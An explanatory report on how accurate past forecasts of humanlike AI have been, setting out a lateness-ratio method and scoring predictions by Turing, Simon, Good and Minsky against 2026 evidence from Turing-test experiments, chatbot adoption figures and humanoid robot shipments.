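# How accurate were past predictions about humanlike artificial agents?

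## What counts as a prediction, and how to score one

Since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers, expert panels, film-makers and companies have described machines that would talk, do housework, comfort people or pass for a person, and many gave a year. Many of those years have passed, so we can compare the forecasts with what engineers had built by December 2026. Scoring them takes judgment, because forecasters rarely wrote their predictions to be scored, and a small change in how one reads a forecast can turn a hit into a miss.

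In this report, a humanlike agent is a machine meant to converse, act or keep company as a person would, with or without a body. A conversational agent, such as a chatbot, is a program that deals with people mainly through written or spoken language. Human-level AI is a machine that can do roughly the whole range of mental work people can do. Surveys of experts define human-level AI in different ways, so their predicted dates do not always refer to the same thing.

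"Embodiment" can mean having a physical body with sensors and limbs, or the theory that intelligence requires such a body. A forecaster who holds the theory will tend to expect good robots to come before machines that converse well.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 1*, count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, including timelines, conditional scenarios, plans that someone claims would work, and general claims about obstacles. The scoring below applies only to dated forecasts, which state that a described thing will exist or be in use by a given year, because only a timeline can be late. Resolution means deciding whether such a forecast came true and, if so, in which year. Statements that something "may" happen are excluded because they hold whatever happens. The engineer Dan Luu left them unscored for that reason when he went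 through a book by the physicist Michio Kaku. Fiction is a borderline case. A film set in a given year shows machines existing then without anyone asserting that they will, so it is a weak forecast unless its makers said elsewhere that they expected such machines by that year.

### The Turing test and the Delphi method

Many forecasts take their criterion for success from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer, and must say which is which. The person tries to help the interrogator, and the computer tries to mislead. Turing hid the players' voices and bodies because he wanted a "fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man" and saw little point in making a thinking machine look human.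 He did not fix how long a game should last or how many games a machine must play, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, and scholars still dispute the pass mark. The figures people usually cite, five minutes of questioning and a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification, come from Turing's forecast about computers at the end of the century. *The Turing Test*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats the duration and percentage as adjustable in the test but fixed in the forecast. A prediction that "a machine will pass the Turing test by 2030" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the judges, the length of the game and the pass mark.

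A Delphi study is a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. The method comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, where participants sat in separate cubicles to keep their opinions independent, according to INFORMS's *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment*. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, lists its three features as anonymous opinion, controlled feedback and a statistical group answer. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, illustrate the steps with a question about when reliable weather forecasts would arrive. Each panel member spread a probability over a series of future periods, and the researchers calculated the year by which that member gave the event an even chance. The median year was 1975, and half the answers lay between 1972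 and 1988. The next questionnaire told the panel roughly where the consensus lay and asked dissenters for their reasons. Opinions converge over the rounds, and in this study the spread on repeated questions typically shrank to about five eighths of its original width, which shows agreement but not necessarily accuracy. Dalkey reports that accuracy also rose over the rounds, but he used questions whose answers the experimenters could check, so his result is weak evidence that the method improves forecasts of dates thirty years away. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, also published by RAND, judged the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

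### The lateness ratio

To score a forecast, you need its exact wording, the year it was made, the target year, and the kind of event it describes. The kind of event matters most, and forecasters leave it out most often. A laboratory may demonstrate a machine decades before a company sells it, and the product may be on sale for years before ordinary households use it.

With those facts settled, one number says how far off the timing was:

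lateness ratio = (event year − forecast year) / (predicted year − forecast year)

A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exactly right. The event came sooner than the forecaster expected if the ratio is below 1, and later if it is above 1. Suppose someone in 1980 predicts that companies will sell a robot butler by 2000, 20 years later. The table shows four hypothetical outcomes for this prediction.

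| What happens | Calculation | Lateness ratio | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales begin in 1990 | 10 / 20 | 0.5 | early |
| Sales begin in 2001 | 21 / 20 | 1.05 | right |
| Sales begin in 2010 | 30 / 20 | 1.5 | late |
| No sales by December 2026 | 46 / 20 so far | above 2.3 | still unfulfilled |

The last row gives only a lower bound. Nobody knows when, or whether, the butler will arrive, so the ratio can only grow from 2.3. The bound is even less informative for a forecast that has not yet fallen due. A prediction made in 2016 about 2036 has a bound of 0.5 in 2026, which does not show whether the prediction will prove accurate.

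A prediction can count as "right" if it is within a tenth either way (0.9 to 1.1), a workable but arbitrary tolerance. If a forecaster gives a range of years, an event inside the range counts as right, and an event outside it is measured from the nearer end. If someone predicts something "by 2000" and it happens in 1990, the prediction is true but is still marked "early", because the forecaster misjudged the pace.

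The ratio has a weakness with short forecasts. A three-year forecast that comes true after six years scores 2, the same as a thirty-year forecast that comes true after sixty, but few people would consider the two errors equal. It helps to also give the number of years by which the forecast missed.

A forecaster's confidence is harder to score than a date. Gordon and Helmer's panels gave dates at even odds, so if they judged well, about half the events should have come late. The researchers also asked three of the panels when they would feel 90 per cent sure. For events with an even-odds date no later than 2000, that second date was about 1.8 times as far in the future as the first. So an event with a lateness ratio of 1.8 would have come well after the panel's even-odds date, but around the time the same experts thought it nearly certain. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*,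 a grant-maker's review of old forecasting exercises, found that most give little or no indication of confidence, or use words like "possibly" and "likely" that cover very different odds. If an event comes later than such a forecast predicted, the date was wrong, but that doesn't show the forecaster was overconfident.

### Where scoring goes wrong

Vague wording is the biggest problem in scoring predictions. Gordon and Helmer conceded that many of their questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a single date for something that could only develop gradually. As they reworded an item on personality-altering drugs from round to round, the panel's middle date moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. They could not say how much of the shift came from the wording, because the panel had also seen feedback and its membership had partly changed. But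 the event cannot have been very clearly defined if its date moved 67 years within one study.

Another forecast from 1964, quoted by Open Philanthropy, shows how the verdict can depend on whether a prediction means that something exists or that it is in widespread use. It predicted that "a central data storage facility with wide access" for information retrieval would begin operating between 1971 and 1991. Open Philanthropy asks whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions. If it means thousands, the forecast was right, because online databases had that many users well within the window. If it means routine use by billions of people worldwide, the forecast was late, because that didn't happen until the twenty-first century. Measured against 1991, the end of the window, the lateness ratio is then at least 37/27, or about 1.4.

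Hindsight also distorts how we read predictions. Drawing on work that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, Armstrong and colleagues point out that people come to see past events as inevitable and revise their memories until they recall having been right. Their remedy is to score only the prediction as its author wrote it at the time and to disregard later clarifications. But the scorer's own hindsight remains a problem. Somebody who has used a fluent chatbot may find it hard to believe that a sensible person once expected the robot housemaid first. A similar problem arises when researchers test AI systems as forecasters. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), information from after the forecast date can leak into a test on past events, and the gold standard is to ask about open questions and wait for the answers. That isn't possible with forecasts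 from the 1960s, because the scorer already knows what happened.

The forecasts people remember are not a representative sample. Open Philanthropy observes that writers who think long-range forecasting works list a few prescient examples, and writers who think it hopeless list a few bad misses. Even a deliberate collection can be narrow. Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 70 per cent of one widely used set of individual AI forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom a single interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Cautious forecasts make poor headlines and tend to be forgotten. In 1960, for example, the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider guessed that people and computers would have fifteen years of thinking in partnership before machines could do much of it alone, but he added that "the 15 may be 10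 or 500". At least one of the most quoted AI predictions, from *Life* magazine in 1970, may be a remark that its supposed speaker never made. A panel's complete list of answers is therefore better evidence about forecasting than any number of famous predictions.

Selection also hides how hard the forecasts were. A forecaster can collect hits by predicting what everybody expects, and the lateness ratio does not account for this. Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes reported on the nonfiction predictions of three science-fiction writers. The scorers had also guessed how far each prediction departed from the conventional wisdom of its day. These guesses were made in hindsight, but using them is better than treating all hits alike.

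When a forecast combines several abilities in one machine, each ability needs its own score. Suppose a writer in 1970 predicted that by 1990 a robot would be able to hold a conversation and cook dinner. If conversation arrived in 2020 and cooking had not arrived by the end of 2026, the conversation part would have a ratio of 2.5, and the forecast as a whole would be unfulfilled, with a ratio above 2.8. A reader given only one of these figures would miss either that conversation arrived or that the writer also promised cooking.

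Scorers can also introduce bundling, usually by adding embodiment to the requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy said that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, was not close to passing the Turing test, partly because it "neither perceives nor acts". Turing's rules require neither. Some later versions of the test do require perceptual and motor skills, and a forecast about one of those should have a different date from a forecast about typed conversation.

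Careful people will still disagree. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited the inventor Ray Kurzweil with an accuracy of 86 per cent, while Luu, working from the list of predictions that Diamandis had cited, arrived at 7 per cent. Karnofsky did not always agree with the scorings his own blog published. People can disagree even when a prediction specifies a number. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 33 per cent of the judges in a competition, which on its face satisfies Turing's limit of 70 per cent correct identifications, and some people announced that it had passed the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that the trial was far too small to show how an average interrogator would fare. If the scorer accepts the announcement, Turing's forecast gets a ratio of 64/50, or 1.28; if not, the scorer has to look for a later event. Scorers cannot avoid such choices, but they can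 state which reading produced the verdict and, where an equally reasonable reading gives a different verdict, report both.

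## What exists in December 2026: talking programs and humanlike robots

By December 2026, programs could pass for people in typed conversation, and more than a billion people used chatbots. Manufacturers were shipping tens of thousands of humanoid robots, though hardly any went to households. To score a forecast, you need to know the year each of these things happened. For typed conversation, there are several possible years, depending on which experiment you accept.

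### Passing for a person in typed conversation

Since the 1970s, programs have fooled people when the set-up offered another explanation for their mistakes. In 1972 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues gave other psychiatrists transcripts of interviews with paranoid patients and with PARRY, a program that imitated one. The psychiatrists did no better than chance at picking out the program. Shieber (1994) gives the usual explanation in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, which is that paranoid people often ignore questions or give irrelevant answers, so a program's failures look like symptoms.

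The organisers of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for the most humanlike program, also helped the machines in the first round, in 1991. Shieber, a referee, writes that they confined each conversation to a single topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile". Ten judges spent about seven minutes each with six programs and two people. Five judges mistook the winning program for a person, but its topic was "whimsical conversation", so nonsense counted as a good answer. Across all six programs, the judges made this mistake in 8 of 60 judgements, or 13 per cent. Three judges also mistook a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare for a computer. The contest dropped its topic limits in 1995 and last ran as a Turing test in 2018. Nobody ever won its $25,000 award for a program that judges could not tell from a person.

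The 2014 event with the chatbot Eugene Goostman had a similar weakness. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a program had passed the test for the first time. According to Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014), 30 judges held five-minute typed interviews, and the program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for odd answers. It fooled slightly more than the 30 per cent of judges that the organisers required for a pass. *no the turing test has not been passed* (2014), a post on a Harvard blog, objected that Turing wanted judges to do no better than chance, whereas these judges were right almost 70 per cent of the time. A judge also told the blogger that each five-minute session covered two conversations at once.

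Better evidence comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they ran a public online game in which people took OpenAI's GPT-4, with its best set of instructions, for a human 49.7 per cent of the time. The figure was 54 per cent in a controlled version with five-minute conversations, described in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). But each interrogator in these tests talked to only one partner before answering "human" or "machine", so wrong answers could reflect a general tendency to trust or suspect rather than anything the partner said. Interrogators recognised real people as human only about two thirds of the time.

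Turing's own game has three players, which makes it harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare the machine directly with a person. Jones and Bergen released the first results from this version in March 2025, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, and added longer games in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). The interrogator held both conversations at once on a split screen. A program indistinguishable from a human should win half the games. Jones and Bergen tested students and, separately, online participants who were paid. They also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention.

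| Program | Persona | Students, 5 minutes | Online participants, 5 minutes | Online participants, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | yes | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | yes | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B (Meta) | yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | no | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | no | 18% | 27% | 17% |

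Across both groups, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human in 73 per cent of the five-minute games, more often than they chose the real people. The persona was a set of instructions to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without it, the program was still told that it was in a Turing test and had to seem human, but the figure fell to 36 per cent. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the programs can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so.

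The 15-minute games only partly address the complaint that five minutes is too short. Among online participants, LLaMa's share fell from 65 to 56 per cent and ELIZA's from 27 to 17 per cent, which suggests that extra time helps interrogators somewhat, though LLaMa's drop is small enough to be chance. GPT-5's result can't be compared with GPT-4.5's in this way, because the researchers had to switch models after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5.

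Interrogators mostly made small talk. They did worst when they asked about the weather or human experiences, such as the feeling of wind on one's face, perhaps because the programs had learned from a lot of writing about such things. They did better when they said something bizarre or told the program to ignore its instructions.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a longer test in Finnish in May 2026, with games of 30 to 100 minutes. They expected the program, ChatGPT 5.2, to fail because it had learned from far less Finnish than English. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The program wrote its own role instructions from the description that the human players received, so Bergen's doubt may not apply to newer models. But the evidence is weaker than the length of the games suggests, because the median judge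 asked only five questions and the researchers told the program to make each answer about as long as the human's. With so few judges, the result also doesn't rule out a modest ability to spot the machine.

March 2025 is the best date for the first pass on a strict reading of the test, since the interrogators could compare the program with a person and still did no better than chance. Turing's forecast was less demanding, and GPT-4 met its 70 per cent limit in 2023 if a two-player game counts. The 2014 claim rests on the same limit, which is a weak standard unless the judges are careful. Among Jones and Bergen's online participants, ELIZA came within three percentage points of meeting it. Voters at a festival in India had already rated the chatbot Cleverbot 59 per cent human in 2011, against 63 per cent for the people taking part.

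Some forecasts could be met only at an even later date, because they require longer tests. The bet between Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, for example, calls for two-hour interviews. Jones and Bergen leave games of an hour or more, and games with expert interrogators, to future work.

### Spoken conversation

Many forecasts were about machines that talk aloud. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking with nine voice systems and played the recordings to 397 participants, who judged whether the second speaker was human. Participants took the systems for people between 7 and 31 per cent of the time. They correctly identified real people as human 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese. The systems followed and remembered the conversation nearly as well as people did, but they spoke with too regular a rhythm and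 little convincing emotion. Li and colleagues finished collecting these judgments in September 2025, so the results don't cover voice systems released since then.

Talking also seems to make programs worse at completing tasks. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on 278 customer-service tasks. The agents completed 31 to 51 per cent with clear sound and 26 to 38 per cent with background noise and varied accents, while GPT-5 completed 85 per cent in text. A forecast of a machine that talks like a person would therefore come true later than one about typed conversation, and on this evidence it had not come true by late 2025.

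### Translation, dictation and chatbots in everyday use

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating more than sixty Russian sentences into English. This early demonstration calls for caution when scoring forecasts, because the computer had a vocabulary of only 250 words and the organisers had picked the sentences. In 1997 the search engine AltaVista put a free translator, Babel Fish, on the web, so anyone could get a rough and often clumsy translation of a foreign page. Google opened its own service in 2006 and said ten years later that more than 500 million people used it. In 2016 it also began replacing its old method with neural networks, which its researchers said cut errors by about 60 per cent on average. Forecasts of translation good enough to get the gist therefore came true around 1997, and forecasts of fairly fluent translation came true around 2016.

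Speech recognition followed much the same timetable. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which went on sale in 1997, let people dictate to a home computer without pausing between words. Apple put the voice assistant Siri on its phones in 2011. In 2016, Microsoft researchers reported a program that transcribed recorded telephone conversations about as accurately as professional transcribers.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that could discuss almost anything, to the public in November 2022. A year later the company reported 100 million weekly users. In July 2026 it announced more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reported that by December more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week and more than 100 million paid for it. About 250 million people a week used its voice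 feature in November, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿，搜索量达谷歌五分之一*, an automatically written news item. If that is right, many people talk aloud to a machine even though it doesn't sound like a person. All these figures are OpenAI's own counts and cover only ChatGPT.

Use of chatbots for companionship is harder to measure, because people use both specialised apps such as Replika, launched in 2017, and general chatbots. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's use of media, surveyed 1,060 teenagers in 2025. It found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion, defined as any program they used as a friend or character to talk to, and that about half used one at least a few times a month.

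Personal agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping or sending email, are newer. OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month in December 2026, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, December 2026). *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, October 2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's agent in a month and a half. Fewer people probably delegate work to an agent, because setting up an account is a much smaller step than letting a program spend your money.

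### Humanlike robots

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 vary by a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares counts of 19,100 and 22,000 from two market researchers with a Chinese industry alliance's claim of 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. A third research firm, IDC, counted nearly 25,000, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports a figure of more than 40,000 from another Chinese industry body, which also puts China's share of the world total at 97 per cent. The three research firms roughly agree, and industry bodies have a reason to prefer large numbers, so 19,000 to 25,000 is the safer range. Part of the disagreement may come from what each source counts as a humanoid, since some of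 the manufacturers sell robots with two arms on a wheeled base.

Few of these machines do the work that forecasters had in mind. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026) breaks down by use the 22,000 robots that the research firm Counterpoint counted. Entertainment, research, education and the collection of training data accounted for more than 60 per cent, guiding visitors and shoppers for about 19 per cent, manufacturing for 13 per cent and logistics for 5 per cent. All other uses made up less than 3 per cent, or fewer than 700 robots. Housework isn't among the uses listed, though some robots bought for entertainment may end up in homes, and UBTech, a large manufacturer, has started a brand for companionship and education in the home.

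Factory work has gone further. The same article describes AgiBot's robots working on production lines for electronics and car parts, and a wheeled model from the company Galbot that passed its acceptance tests at a battery maker in March 2026. The industry body that Tao and Zhang cite refers to "routine deployment", but *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports only that manufacturers were putting robots to work on trial factory lines. That account fits better with manufacturing's 13 per cent share.

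Shipment figures also don't show how much a robot does by itself. In October 2025 the robot company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid for the home, at $20,000 or $499 a month. 1X offered to have an employee steer Neo remotely through chores it had not learned. The Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern, who tried the robot before the launch, reported that a remote operator had controlled everything she saw it do. A forecast of a robot servant surely meant one that worked without a hidden operator, so a sale of this kind does not fulfil it.

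Robots have improved fastest at running. In April 2025, the winner of a half-marathon for humanoids in Beijing took 2 hours and 40 minutes and needed three battery changes. A year later, a robot from the phone maker Honor won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than any human has run the distance, according to the Associated Press. The winner found its own way along the course, but people steered more than half of the other entrants remotely.

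Housework is harder because every home is different and the objects in it move, bend and break. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed wheeled robots with two arms tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not been trained in, but the robots were still far from something an owner could leave alone all day. Later that year, the winning program in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest of 50 household activities in a simulated home, scored 26 per cent, including credit for partly finished tasks.

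The household robot that did become common looks nothing like a person. The American company iRobot began selling the Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner, in 2002 and had sold more than 50 million robots by 2024. The Roomba fulfils forecasts that robots would clean floors, but not forecasts that they would do housework in general.

The table gives the dates for scoring the predictions. A technology is in widespread use once tens of millions of people have it or use it regularly.

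| Ability | First convincing demonstration | Widespread use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing for a person in typed chat | 2025 (2023 with two players) | not measured | Jones and Bergen |
| Passing for a person in speech | not yet, as of late 2025 | not yet | Li and colleagues |
| Discussing almost any topic | 2022 | 2023 | OpenAI |
| Translating everyday text | 1997 (rough), 2016 (fairly fluent) | by 2016 | Google |
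| Taking dictation | 1997 | 2010s | Dragon, Apple |
| Keeping company in text | 2017 | by 2025 | Common Sense Media |
| Running errands online | 2025 | only beginning in 2026 | Fortune, CNA |
| Vacuuming floors | 2002 | 2010s | iRobot |
| Running a half-marathon | 2025 | no everyday use | Associated Press |
| Factory work by humanoids | 2026 | not yet | 杨 |
| General housework without help | partial, 2025 | not yet | Physical Intelligence, 杨 |

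## The founders of AI on human-level machines, 1950 to 1970

Most of the first researchers to predict when human-level machines would arrive were trying to build them. Their dates were usually decades too early, though a journalist may have invented the most notorious forecast attributed to them.

### Turing's forecast for the year 2000

Turing predicted in 1950 that "in about fifty years' time" people would be able to program a computer to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would "not have more than 70 per cent chance" of telling the players apart after five minutes of questioning. He also specified that the computer would have about a billion binary digits (125 megabytes) of memory, half the size he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. This was below the lowest estimate he cited for the brain, because he thought people used most of their storage for visual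 impressions.

Turing expected programming to be the main difficulty, and thought computers probably didn't need to become any faster. He calculated that sixty people working at his own rate of a thousand digits a day could write a billion digits of program in fifty years, if they never threw anything away. He wanted a faster method, and suggested building a machine with a mind like a child's and teaching it.

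Programs met the 70 per cent limit in 2023 in a two-player game and in 2025 in the three-player game Turing described, which gives lateness ratios of 1.46 and 1.5. His hardware estimates were much further off. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which did about as well as real people in the 2025 experiment, consists of 405 billion numbers. At sixteen binary digits each, they take up about 6,500 times the memory Turing allowed. It also needs roughly 800 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word, which would have taken a 1950 computer decades. A smaller program might have passed too, so these figures are an upper limit on what the game requires. Turing was right that teaching a program would work better than writing everything by hand, since engineers train such programs on huge amounts of text.

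Turing's other forecast for the end of the century was that people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This is hard to score, but anyone who spoke that way in 2000, or even in 2026, could expect to be contradicted. Turing may have wanted to provoke argument. According to Jack Copeland's introduction to Turing's paper, Turing's friend Robin Gandy said the paper was intended less as philosophy than "as propaganda", to make people take computers seriously.

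### Simon on chess champions and "any work that a man can do"

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, were bolder. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) describes a talk they wrote together and Simon delivered. Simon said that "machines that think" already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no year for that, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, lists four predictions from the talk that had a ten-year deadline. A computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. Within the same ten years, most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

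IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so the chess forecast has a ratio of 4. The score for the theorem forecast depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, but people had supplied the conjecture. A stricter scorer would date the theorem to the 2020s, which gives a ratio above 6. The music forecast can't be scored without knowing which critics Simon had in mind. Most theories in psychology still weren't computer programs in 2026.

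In his best-known forecast, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that people usually quote this without the surrounding passage, in which Simon applies the economic principle of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine does bookkeeping a hundred times as fast as a person but clears rubble only twice as fast. An owner with a limited number of machines will use them for bookkeeping and hire people to clear rubble. Simon expected people to keep the jobs where machines had the smallest advantage. These included work that needed "flexible manipulation" of rough surroundings, such as some manual labour and driving earth-moving equipment, as well as some problem-solving without a set procedure and face-to-face services.

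Muehlhauser's conclusion that Simon may not have been predicting human-level AI at all seems too generous. Comparative advantage explains why people would still have jobs even if machines could do everything, so Simon does not take back his technical claim in this passage. The claim was still unfulfilled in 2026, with a ratio above 3.3. But the passage does show that Simon expected ordinary working life to change much less than the famous sentence suggests.

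Simon's account of which work people would keep has proved more accurate. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that the article's predictions "hold up remarkably well". Those predictions were easy to satisfy in 1980, when people still did nearly every kind of work. A harder test is whether machines later took over jobs in the order Simon implied. For manual work, they largely did. In 2026 robots still couldn't do general housework unaided, and few of the humanoids that manufacturers shipped went to factories. People also still did most face-to-face service, although chatbots could provide much advice and even some companionship without meeting anyone in person. Simon was least accurate about open-ended problem-solving, which became one of the main uses of chatbots.

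Langlois expected the division of work between people and machines to last for economic reasons. Firms usually find it cheaper to redesign a job around a narrow machine than to build a machine as adaptable as a person, so a machine makes the plywood while a carpenter still builds the house. This turned out to be wrong for desk work, because one general program can now write, translate and do calculations, but it was still a fair description of house building in 2026.

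### Good's moving date and Minsky's generation

I.J. Good, a British mathematician and former codebreaker, predicted machines well beyond human level. Muehlhauser traced Good's forecasts over eleven years. In 1959 Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. The guess applied only if someone built one within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not.

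In 1962 he explained how it might happen. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's potential would cost many times more, but one with the potential of the baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People would then educate this machine and ask it to design a better one, and science would advance explosively. He guessed this would happen in 1978, at a cost of around $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

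By 1965 Good was more cautious. He thought it "more probable than not" that "within the twentieth century" someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he again expected one within a few decades, and Muehlhauser found a more exact date in the article, "c. 1994 ± 10". Between 1962 and 1970, Good's predicted date moved sixteen years later, twice the time that had passed, though the events he described differ somewhat. No machine had met his 1965 definition by December 2026.

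Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime. Because he said "may", the prediction cannot be scored as right or wrong. He was firmer in 1967, when he wrote that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

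If a generation is thirty years, Minsky's deadline was 1997. His forecast covers only intellect, so robots' clumsiness doesn't count against it. A lenient scorer could say it came true in 2022, when ChatGPT could discuss almost any subject, which gives a ratio of 1.8. A scorer who takes "substantially solved" to mean human-level AI would call it unfulfilled, with a ratio above 1.9. Both readings are reasonable, and they make little difference to how late the forecast was.

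### The *Life* magazine quotation

In November 1970 *Life* published Brad Darrach's article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight, and it would reach genius level within months of starting to educate itself. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this timetable somewhat wishful and commonly replied, "give us 15 years".

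Minsky denied saying it in writing at the time, according to histories of AI by Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier that Muehlhauser cites, and in a later interview he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, told McCorduck that many quotations in the article were "imaginary or completely out of context". Raphael also said that Darrach had described watching Shakey hurry from office to office, but that the team was changing computers during the visit and never showed the robot working.

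Darrach made easily checked errors, spelling the robot's name "Shaky" and calling Alan Turing "Ronald". He also claimed that Shakey, with the right equipment, could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but Crevier says it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Minsky's actual expectations in 1970 are less clear. He later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser found no record of either man saying anything of the kind before 1977. Still, a forecast of three to eight years fits badly with Minsky's 1967 prediction of "within a generation", and Darrach was an unreliable reporter, so the quotation is poor evidence of what Minsky or the field believed. The table includes it only because people often repeat it.

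| Forecast | Predicted year | What happened | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing 1950: 70 per cent limit in the imitation game | 2000 | 2023 (two players) or 2025 (three) | 1.46 or 1.5 |
| Simon 1957: world chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | 4.0 |
| Simon 1957: important new theorem | 1967 | 1996 or the 2020s | 3.9 or above 6 |
| Simon 1957: psychology in the form of programs | 1967 | unfulfilled | above 6.9 |
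| Good 1959: "really useful artificial brain" | 1972–1989 | 2022, if a chatbot counts | 2.1 |
| Simon 1960: any work a person can do | 1980 | unfulfilled | above 3.3 |
| Good 1962: educated machine that designs better ones | 1978 | unfulfilled | above 4.0 |
| Good 1965: ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | unfulfilled | above 1.7 |
| Minsky 1967: few compartments of intellect left | about 1997 | 2022 or unfulfilled | 1.8 or above 1.9 |
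| Good 1970: ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | unfulfilled | above 1.6 |
| *Life* 1970, disputed: average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | unfulfilled | above 7.0 |

Turing's ratio is the best in the table, partly because he was predicting fifty years ahead. He was off by 23 or 25 years, and Simon was off by 30 on chess, so their errors in years are closer than their ratios of 1.5 and 4.

### Why the optimism seemed reasonable

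In the summer of 1956, researchers met at Dartmouth College to study how machines might use language, form concepts and improve themselves. *AI prediction case study 1* argues that the organisers had good reason to be confident. Several of them had built computers or designed programming languages, and they were used to breaking hard problems into simple models that worked. Computers could already do mathematics that otherwise required highly trained people. Nobody yet had strong reason to think that understanding an English sentence, which any child can do, would be harder.

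Early results seemed to support these predictions. According to Dreyfus, Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a standard work on logic, and a program by Arthur Samuel beat a former draughts champion of Connecticut.

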